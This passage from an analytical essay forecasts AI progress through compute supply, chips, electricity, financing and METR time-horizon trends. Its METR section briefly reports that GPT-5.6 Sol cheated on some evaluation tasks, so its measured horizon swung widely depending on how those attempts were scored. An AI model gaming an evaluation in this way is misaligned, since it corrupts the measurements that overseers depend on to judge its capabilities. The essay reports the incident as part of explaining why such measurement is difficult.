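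Developers could try to replace continual learning with compute by giving the model everything it has ever seen on the job. Someone who read for a full working year of 2,000 hours, at 250 words a minute, would read 30 million words, or about 40 million tokens. That is about 300 times the longest text Meta used to train Llama 3. The arithmetic of standard attention grows with the square of the length:

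300² = 90,000 times as much

*From AGI to ASI* mentions designs in which the amount of arithmetic grows only in proportion to the length of the text, and systems that look up old information. With the first kind of design, the year of text would take 300 times as much arithmetic instead of 90,000 times. So the missing ability is partly a matter of compute, and a better method would help far more than a larger computer. But a model could hold a year of text without learning from it, and neither ARC-AGI-3 nor a mathematical proof tests whether a model gets better at a job over months.

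SSI may have made progress. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported in August 2026 that SSI's first model apparently updates its parameters while it reads. The article relied on unnamed experts and a researcher's post about a model from an unnamed company, so it is weak evidence that anyone has solved the problem.

### Forming new concepts

Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind thinks models may face an "abstraction barrier". They learn from text in which people have already turned the world into concepts such as force and cause, and they may be unable to form equally basic concepts from raw observations. *From AGI to ASI* illustrates the idea with a hypothetical model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton in that text. Such a model seems very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. Demis Hassabis, who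 runs Google DeepMind, proposed a similar test in 2025, using what Einstein knew in the early 1900s, and said no AI could pass it.

AI systems have since done mathematics that few people expected so soon. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. In October, the company proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve approximately. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse*, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof used a completely new construction. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, with the company's model Claude.

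These results show that models can do more than recombine known proofs in minor ways. They are weaker evidence about the abstraction barrier, because people had already stated the problems and defined most of the concepts involved. *From AGI to ASI* uses the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between exploring an existing space of ideas and creating a new one, and classifies theorem proving as exploration. A new construction in a proof makes that distinction less clear, but it is still a much smaller conceptual advance than a new theory of physics.

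The barrier also matters less for general intelligence than for what might come after it. Most skilled people never invent a concept as basic as force, so a system could do nearly all of their work without that ability. The DeepMind report discusses the barrier as an obstacle between human-level AI and superintelligence.

### Work that a computer can't check

Mathematics and programming are also alike in that a computer can check the result. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and consider it transformative, but they disagree with the laboratories about how far success on checkable tasks carries over to other work. In their own study of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected both papers that AI agents produced.

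METR's latest measurements suggest the same thing. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026) describes an update to METR's time-horizon tests that added longer and more open-ended tasks. Models kept improving exponentially at checkable work. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

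Reinforcement learning is the likely cause, since no automatic test can grade a research question or a piece of advice the way it grades code. Andrej Karpathy gave this explanation in The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* (2026), and Pachocki agrees that current algorithms improve easily measured abilities faster. An earlier essay from AI as Normal Technology predicted that large gains from models training on their own attempts would be the exception, though it named programming as a promising case.

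A growing gap could mean that judgement has stopped improving, or that it is improving steadily while progress in mathematics and programming speeds up. Two evaluations and two rejected papers are too little evidence to tell which.

More of the current reinforcement learning would probably widen the gap, because it adds compute where rewards are already available. Pretraining might narrow it, because text contains many examples of good judgement that no computer could grade, and Sutskever describes pretraining as making a model better at more or less everything. He also expects methods that estimate partway through a task whether it is going well, which would let a model learn before the final result. This would make training more efficient, but in his view it wouldn't fix the deeper problem of poor generalisation.

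## Whether the supply of compute can keep growing

The world's stock of AI chips is growing quickly, but not as quickly as the compute used in the largest training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, while the compute used in the largest training runs has grown 5× a year. When sales grow steadily at 2.5× a year, the total stock soon grows at the same rate. If both trends continue, the largest run's share of the world's AI capacity will double every year.

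That share is still small, so fivefold growth could continue for a while. How long depends on how much of the world's capacity one company can put into a single run, and on whether there is enough electricity and money for the stock to keep growing at 2.5×.

### How long a run should last

A developer can use more compute without buying more chips by training for longer. Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020. But a long run commits the developer to the methods and chips it had at the start.

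Suppose a developer has chosen a release date and is deciding how early to start training. An earlier start gives more computing time but means using older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of T years produces effective compute in proportion to

T × e^(−gT)

T is the time spent training, and e^(−gT) is how good the starting chips and methods are compared with those available at release. The product is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that software improves 3× a year and chip performance per dollar 1.35× a year:

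g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40

T = 1 / 1.40 ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

The longest worthwhile training run is estimated to last between 6.1 and 14.2 months. A developer planning a longer run would do better to start later. If runs keep lengthening at their current rate, they will reach this limit around May 2027, though the date could be anywhere from August 2025 to September 2029.

The limit on training run length gets shorter if software improves faster. Anson Ho's more recent estimate is that software improves 10× a year, which would make the best length only 4.6 months. GPT-4.5's run probably took about four months, so runs may already be close to the limit. If they stop getting longer, growth in training compute drops from 5× to about 3.6× a year unless developers add chips faster.

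### Chips and memory

Sales of AI computing capacity grew about 6× in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 was new, then settled at 2.5× a year. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chip generation, Rubin. Other suppliers are growing fast. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing capacity of the TPUs that Broadcom ships for Google doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

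Chip performance per dollar is improving 1.49× a year, so spending must grow about 1.7× a year for capacity to grow 2.5×. The improvement comes in jumps. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Some of the early growth will be hard to repeat. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) notes that before ChatGPT, factories already made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games. Manufacturers could switch existing production lines to AI chips, which helped the world's AI capacity grow a thousandfold from the start of 2022. Now that AI takes up much more of that production, further growth depends more on building new factories.

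The most immediate shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies it with data. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), projects that the shortage will last until at least the end of 2027. Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all'AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026), which covers a report by the credit-rating agency Moody's, reports that customers have already booked almost all the AI memory that manufacturers will produce in 2027 and 2028. Advanced packaging, the process that joins memory and processor, is also in short supply. Manufacturers are wary of building too much, and *The IEA Weighs in* projects that they will modestly expand existing factories instead of building many new ones.

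### Who has the chips

Five cloud companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent most of what they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the leading AI developers were using in December 2025:

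| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Share of 16 million in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

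The estimate for OpenAI is among the more reliable because the company disclosed its power capacity, which grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that the estimate for Anthropic starts from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors. That estimate therefore depends partly on what a competitor believed.

The total of 16 million is also uncertain because it depends on how long new chips take to install. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes a delay of one quarter, which leaves 16 million running. If the delay were two quarters, 12 million would have been running, and the five developers' combined share would rise from 38% to about half.

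The compute that OpenAI and Anthropic don't use runs other companies' models, recommendation systems for social media, image generators and scientific software. The two companies can therefore grow faster than the industry for a while by renting capacity that others would have used. Epoch AI gives an example in which the two start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in 2.5 years and passes 80% within five. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the world's total.

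### How much of its compute a company can give to one run

A single training run competes for compute with everything else the company does. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training and the other half to answer users. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports rough estimates that users' demand for tokens is growing about 10× a year, while the number of tokens the world's chips could produce is growing 3–4×.

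The table below extends the fivefold trend from Grok 4. It assumes that each training run lasts 100 days at the speed per chip that Meta achieved with Llama 3, and that world capacity grows 2.5× a year from 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The company doing the training starts with 10% of that capacity, and its capacity grows a third faster than the world's, as in Epoch AI's example.

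| End of year | Run on the 5× trend | H100-equivalents needed | Share of world capacity | Share of the company's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.4 million | 4% | 27% |
| 2027 | 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 7 million | 7% | 41% |
| 2028 | 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 36 million | 14% | 61% |
| 2029 | 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 180 million | 29% | 92% |
| 2030 | 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 900 million | 58% | 137% |

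On these assumptions, the trend becomes very difficult to sustain by 2028 and impossible in 2030. In 2028, one run would take most of a leading company's chips for more than three months, so the company would have to turn away paying customers or stop most of its experiments.

Developers have two ways to postpone this. Training for 8.6 months instead of 100 days cuts the number of chips needed by a factor of 2.6, and switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic could cut it by another factor of two. With both, the 2030 run would need about 26% of the company's capacity. So a shortage of chips doesn't have to end the trend before 2030, provided that world capacity keeps growing 2.5× a year. That would be about 1.6 billion H100-equivalents in 2030, a hundred times as many as at the end of 2025.

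### The largest data centres

Since August 2024, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI, which tracks construction. These are some of the record-holders and the largest sites that companies plan to open by early 2028:

| Site | Date | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 (now SpaceXAI) | September 2024 | 100,000 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | June 2025 | 300,000 |
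| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | 760,000 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | November 2026 | 1.5 million |
| Goodnight (Google) | Planned for October 2027 | 2.0 million |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | Planned for November 2027 | 3.5 million |
| Hyperion (Meta) | Planned for January 2028 | 3.7 million |

If capacity kept doubling every seven months from Colossus 2's level in November 2026, the record would reach 6 million by January 2028. Hyperion would fall well short of that. Epoch AI may have missed a larger project, since its data covers only an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. But a site of this size takes about two years to build, so a company would need to have started already to open one in early 2028.

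A 100-day run on all of Hyperion at Meta's Llama 3 speed would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about half of what the fivefold trend requires by then. Meta could make up the difference with a longer run or lower precision. It could also divide the run among several sites, as Google probably did for Gemini Ultra.

Power needs grow more slowly than computing capacity because newer chips use less electricity for the same work. The record for power at one site doubles every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. With Nvidia's GB200 chips, the computing equipment needs about 0.83 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, Hyperion would need about 3 gigawatts before cooling, roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors.

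### Electricity

In its November 2026 *World Energy Outlook*, the IEA projects that data centres' electricity use will double to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, 2026). TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030* gives the same outlook in terms of capacity, which rises from about 120 GW now to about 240 GW by 2030, with AI accounting for about 90 GW of the increase.

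An additional 90 GW isn't enough for the stock of AI chips to keep growing 2.5× a year. If the new chips need, on average, half as much power as a GB200 for the same computing capacity, 90 GW would run about 220 million H100-equivalents. With the roughly 40 million in operation at the end of 2026, the total would be 260 million, which growth of 2.5× a year would reach around the end of 2028. If the new chips needed only a quarter as much power as a GB200, the total would be about 480 million, which the same growth rate would reach in late 2029.

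The IEA's projection accounts for shortages of memory, chip packaging and electrical equipment as well as slow grid connections, so it isn't a physical limit on power. It may be too cautious. The 93 large AI data centres the IEA tracks grew from under 2 GW to about 17 GW in the two years to September 2026, and should reach about 50 GW when complete.

Still, electricity systems are slow to expand. *The IEA Weighs in* gives lead times of two to three years for transformers and five for gas turbines. A renewable power project takes one to five years, and a transmission line can take three to five times as long. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, companies have planned far more data-centre capacity than the grid can support, and the IEA doesn't expect them to build all of it.

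Companies can avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own power, but this has been slow too. Developers have proposed 70 GW of generation at data centres, but only 5.6 GW is under construction. Generating power on site also costs more, because a site without a grid connection needs spare generators in case some fail.

### Money

If training costs keep rising 3.5× a year from Grok 4's $490 million, the largest training run will cost about $3 billion by the end of 2026, $36 billion by the end of 2028 and $430 billion by the end of 2030. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) considers three possible costs for the hardware of the largest training cluster in 2030: $200 billion if past trends continue, $30 billion if AI disappoints investors, and $1 trillion if investors become convinced that widespread automation is close.

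Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows the largest cloud companies' capital expenditure (spending on data centres and other long-lived assets) rising from $241 billion in 2024 to $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. The research firm TrendForce forecasts that a broader group of nine companies, including four from China, will spend $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027 (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*). Part of that increase buys no extra compute because component prices are also rising (EconoTimes, *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion*, 2026).

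Analysts expect spending to level off, with the consensus in Vanguard's chart at $1.1 trillion in 2027 and between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion in each of the next three years. If spending stayed flat, the capacity companies add each year would grow only as fast as performance per dollar, or about 1.5× a year. But these forecasts have been much too low before. The Next Web (2026) reports that the consensus for 2026 spending rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

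The cloud companies can no longer pay for their entire AI buildout from their own income. Their capital spending has been growing about 70% a year and their operating cash flow only about 23%, according to Epoch AI figures in The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. On those trends, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. That quarter, Meta's investment exceeded its operating cash flow for the first time, and Amazon's 12-month free cash flow fell to minus $42.4 billion, according to *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026). Alphabet's shares fell 12.3% in one day after it reported results, even though its cloud revenue had doubled.

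Moody's thinks most of these companies can take on more debt. Al Bayan's *شركات كبرى تتعهد بـ 3 تريليونات دولار للذكاء الاصطناعي* puts the future spending commitments of the five largest at over $3 trillion, including $1.3 trillion in leases, some of which last up to 30 years. Not all of the money is for AI.

The AI developers have much less income but are growing faster. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026, and its compute spending reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, although its annualised revenue in February was just over $25 billion. It was relying on investors and further growth to cover the difference.

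Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit, and uses Anthropic as a test. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Lenders have since provided or promised almost that much in debt. The largest deal works like this:

1. A company set up for the purpose borrows up to $34.5 billion from investors and buys more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems.
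2. Anthropic leases the systems for five years, and its payments repay the investors.
3. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. Investors in the other $4.5 billion have no such protection and receive 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt.

Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, and Google is guaranteeing part of the rent. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 GW this way by 2028. If the chips keep costing up to $35 billion per gigawatt, 20 GW of them would cost as much as $700 billion.

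The deal shows that a company doesn't need large profits to build on this scale. It is weaker evidence about the next tenfold increase, because Anthropic's revenue was growing unusually fast and the guarantees came from Broadcom and Google, which profit from selling the chips. If demand for AI fell, both companies would lose sales at the same time as they had to cover other companies' debts.

### The 2024 forecast for 2030

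In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated the largest training run that would be technically possible by 2030. It assumed that companies would be willing to pay, and considered these limits:

| Limit | Largest possible run |
|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Power across many US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Chip manufacturing | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
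| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP |
| Delays inside the computer system | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP |

The last limit exists because a model has to process each batch of text layer by layer, so every training step takes some minimum time. Developers can use larger batches to reduce the number of steps, but beyond a certain size, adding text to a batch hardly improves learning.

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would likely be possible by 2030, and that power would probably be the first limit, followed by chips. It did not forecast whether the industry would choose to do such a run.

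Construction has since been faster than that forecast assumed. Epoch AI expected AI data centres in North America to grow from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to about 30 GW in 2030. The IEA's 93 sites, which aren't all in North America, had reached 17 GW by September 2026. Epoch AI also thought sites of 2 to 5 GW would be feasible by 2030, and Hyperion could reach that range two years early.

Training runs were also on course until mid-2025. Grok 4 used almost exactly as much compute as growth of 4× a year from GPT-4 would predict. From mid-2025, runs would need to grow only about 3× a year to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030. If nobody has trained a larger model than Grok 4 since, they now need to grow about 4.5× a year.

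The forecast holds up even if the IEA's lower outlook for power is right. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP lasting 8.6 months would take about 22 million H100-equivalents at the speed per chip Meta reached in training Llama 3, or 8% of the 260 million that the outlook allows for. But if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP by the end of 2030. A run of that size would take 340 million H100-equivalents, more than the world would have. Even with 8-bit arithmetic, it would take about two thirds of the 260 million.

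The next jump in compute, to between 1,000 and 10,000 times that of Grok 4, would require 5 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. A run at the bottom of that range would take between a tenth and a fifth of the 260 million, depending on precision. One very large company could do this only by giving up much of its other work for most of a year. A run at the top of the range would be out of reach.

### When growth is likely to slow

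Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argued in 2025 that all the main trends could continue to the end of the decade. It listed a change in investors' mood, strict regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research as the most credible reasons the trends might change. Events since then mostly support its optimism about construction. Companies have spent far more than analysts expected, and lenders have financed projects many times larger than the borrowers' revenue.

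By May 2026, however, Epoch AI was warning that frontier developers can't keep increasing their compute this fast unless the economy is transformed. Once they use most of the world's AI compute, they can quadruple their share each year only if the total also quadruples. With performance per dollar improving 1.49× a year, spending would have to grow about 2.7× a year, from $1 trillion in 2027 to $19 trillion in 2030, which is more than 15% of today's gross world product. The AI industry could attract that much money only if it were already speeding up economic growth.

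*Slowdown After 2028* forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so progress equivalent to that of the six years after ChatGPT's release would take 20 to 25 years. That ratio is about right if spending stops growing. Compute would then grow 1.49× a year and take four years to increase about fivefold, which now takes one year.

In the pessimistic case, spending stops growing completely, but this wouldn't affect training runs immediately. Chips that companies have already ordered will keep arriving through 2028, and a developer can still give a larger share of them to one run. A gradual slowdown starting around 2028 seems more likely than a sudden one, with runs growing perhaps two- to threefold a year by the end of the decade. Whether growth then falls further depends mainly on how much customers are willing to pay for AI.

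## What happens to progress if compute grows more slowly

If training compute grows two- or threefold a year instead of fivefold, AI should improve more slowly too. In November 2025, Whitfill and colleagues tried to estimate how much more slowly, measuring capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR gives AI agents a large set of tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. The agent attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

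chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the agent's horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls off as t grows. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. METR also reports a shorter 80% horizon, which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if b is 1.

The three hours in a three-hour horizon are the time a person would take, and agents are usually several times faster. That person is a newcomer to the project, such as a freelancer, and someone who already knew it would take less time. An agent with this horizon doesn't have an even chance on every three-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

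### Where the horizon stood at the end of 2026

From 2019 to 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

By then the best models could do most of METR's tasks, so few tasks were left that could show their limits. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, and in May METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In June, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*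 (2026).

METR added longer tasks in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that, with these tasks included, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could do tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models could do was doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates.

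The Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on many other tests, implies a similar pace. The index has risen about five points with each doubling of the 80% horizon, so a rise of 14 points a year corresponds to a doubling every 4.3 months.

The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizon of any one model. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler redid the analysis with realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

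However, equal multiples of the horizon aren't equally hard to achieve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as the time a human needs rises from about 2 minutes to 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The leading models crossed this easier range between GPT-4 and o1, so the horizon probably overstated their progress in those years. Growth since then has been above that range and isn't inflated in this way.

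Horizons are much shorter on real work at AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate on internal research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's type of curve to those figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, doubling about every five months. This estimate is rough because each curve is fitted to only two points. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the horizon at 80% reliability at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, and finds much slower growth at OpenAI than forecasters had expected.

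### From compute growth to horizon growth

The model that Whitfill and colleagues built has two parts. In the first, the horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Growth rates of quantities that multiply can be added together, so

horizon growth = γ × (training compute growth + software growth)

All the growth rates here are logarithmic. The number γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%.

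In the second part, software improves because researchers run experiments. If A is the efficiency of the software and E is the compute used for experiments, then

rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help. A positive β means that new ideas get harder to find as software improves. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software:

software growth ∝ E^λ / A^β

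If experimental compute grows steadily, software growth settles at the rate that keeps this fraction constant. If software grew faster than that, A^β would outgrow E^λ and slow it down, and if it grew more slowly, the fraction would rise and speed it up. The steady rate is

software growth = (λ/β) × experimental compute growth

If training and experimental compute also grow at the same rate, the two parts combine into

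horizon growth = γ × (1 + λ/β) × compute growth

So the horizon grows in proportion to compute if γ and λ/β stay constant. If compute's growth rate halves, the horizon takes twice as long to double. Growth rates here are measured on a logarithmic scale, so half of fivefold growth a year is about 2.2-fold growth a year, which multiplies compute by five in two years.

The table applies this rule to the old doubling time of seven months and the recent one of 3.6 months, assuming that each went with fivefold growth in compute:

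| Compute growth per year | Horizon growth compared with now | Doubling time, from 7 months | Doubling time, from 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 100% | 7 months | 3.6 months |
| 3× | 68% | 10 months | 5.3 months |
| 2× | 43% | 16 months | 8.4 months |
| 1.49× (flat spending) | 25% | 28 months | 15 months |

### The test on Llama and Qwen

To check that γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues needed models that differed in compute but not in methods. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, since each company trained several sizes with nearly the same methods. They inferred Qwen's horizons from scores on other benchmarks and measured Llama's directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

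If the model is right, plotting horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both. The researchers fitted one slope to all 30 data points, allowing each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906). After the adjustment described next, the slope was about 0.45, so ten times the compute gave about 2.8 times the horizon.

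The line levelled off for the largest models. This may be because Meta trained all three sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the largest had relatively little data for its size. Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this by using the Chinchilla loss formula to replace each model's actual compute with the least that could have reached the same loss. This raised the R² to 0.949, but some of the levelling remained. A curve that allowed γ to fall as compute rises fitted better still, with an R² of 0.972.

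Two families are a small sample, and their models are well below today's frontier. The results are good evidence that more training compute lengthens the horizon when methods stay the same, but they can't show whether experimental compute drives software progress, because the software didn't vary within a family.

### The forecast under OpenAI's plans

Whitfill and colleagues then applied the rule to OpenAI's own spending projections, which The Information had reported in September 2025. On those plans, the company's compute keeps growing at about its historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. The model gives these delays compared with a continued trend:

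| Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability | About 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% reliability | About 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks at 80% reliability | About 7 years |

More distant milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. Suppose the doubling time goes from 7 months to 14. Each remaining doubling then takes seven extra months, so a milestone two doublings away arrives 14 months late and one six doublings away arrives three and a half years late. The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, so it needs more doublings to reach the same length.

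If the levelling in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays are longer. With the curved fit, models reach 50% reliability on one-week tasks seven years late instead of two.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The data behind the forecast can't establish that compute caused the horizon to grow. Compute and the horizon both rose at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, but so did the number of researchers, spending on data and the revenue of AI companies. Any of these would fit the horizon about as well as compute does. Separating their effects would require a period when compute growth changed and growth in the other factors didn't, and OpenAI had no such period up to 2025.

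The test on Llama and Qwen partly fills the gap by supporting a direct effect of training compute. This makes it possible to calculate a lower limit for the effect of a slowdown. If software progress doesn't depend on compute at all and continues at 3.5× a year, the rate Whitfill and colleagues estimated, halving compute growth from its fivefold rate would slow the horizon's growth by 28% instead of 50%.

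The model also leaves out research labour. Whitfill and colleagues added it, using an estimate that labour matters about twice as much as compute for finding new methods. Halving compute growth still slowed the horizon's growth by about 45%. Labour made little difference because OpenAI's staff grew only 1.6× a year, much more slowly than its compute. If AI systems count as researchers, labour could grow much faster. If it grew tenfold a year, the same formula would give a slowdown of about 29%.

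A company can also protect its research for a while by taking chips from other uses. Whitfill and colleagues assume that training and experiments take constant shares of research compute, and that a change in compute affects the horizon immediately. But models take months to train and release, so a slowdown in 2028 might not affect the horizon until 2029.

### The forecast against the measurements of 2026

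The 2026 measurements can't show which of the two forecasts is right, because the trend and the slowdown predict almost the same horizons until 2028. They can test the starting assumption that the horizon doubles every seven months. Starting from GPT-5's three hours in August 2025, that pace gives:

| Date | Seven-month doubling | METR's measurement |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 5.4 hours | 12 hours (5–66), Claude Opus 4.6 |
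| June 2026 | 8 hours | 11.3 to more than 270 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol |
| November 2026 | 13 hours | About 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra |

The February result is barely consistent with the old pace. By November, the horizon was about three times as long as forecast, which put it 11 months ahead. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach a month of full-time work (about 167 hours) in mid-2027, well before both dates in the forecast and before compute growth is likely to slow.

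The one-month milestone would come later on OpenAI's internal tasks. If the time horizon on those tasks doubled every five months from 2.2 hours in October 2026, it would reach 167 hours, or one working month, around May 2029. If compute growth halved at the start of 2028 and horizon growth slowed in proportion, it would reach that level around September 2030 instead. A compute slowdown could therefore matter a great deal for real research work even if it came too late to affect the one-month milestone on METR's tasks.

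Faster growth in compute probably doesn't explain why the horizon began growing faster. Under the proportional rule, shortening the doubling time from seven months to 3.6 would require compute to grow about 23× a year instead of 5×, and public records of chips and spending show no sign of growth that fast across the industry.

Reinforcement learning is one explanation, since developers could multiply it many times over while it was a small part of their total compute. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, had found tenfold annual growth. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute, but this hadn't happened by November.

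Anthropic's recent progress challenges the rule more directly. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and found that its models' scores on a version of the capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5–2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, according to the Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

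Earlier in the year, there was reason to doubt that the acceleration would last. Todd pointed out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Mythos was a single data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi thinks the unreleased models in METR's report rule out a single jump, because they continue along the steeper line.

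METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from AI helping with the research, though Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that number, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. The result doesn't fully refute the proportional rule, because the rule covers all research compute, including experiments, and Anthropic's total compute was growing very fast. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano suggesting that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

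### Developers with less compute

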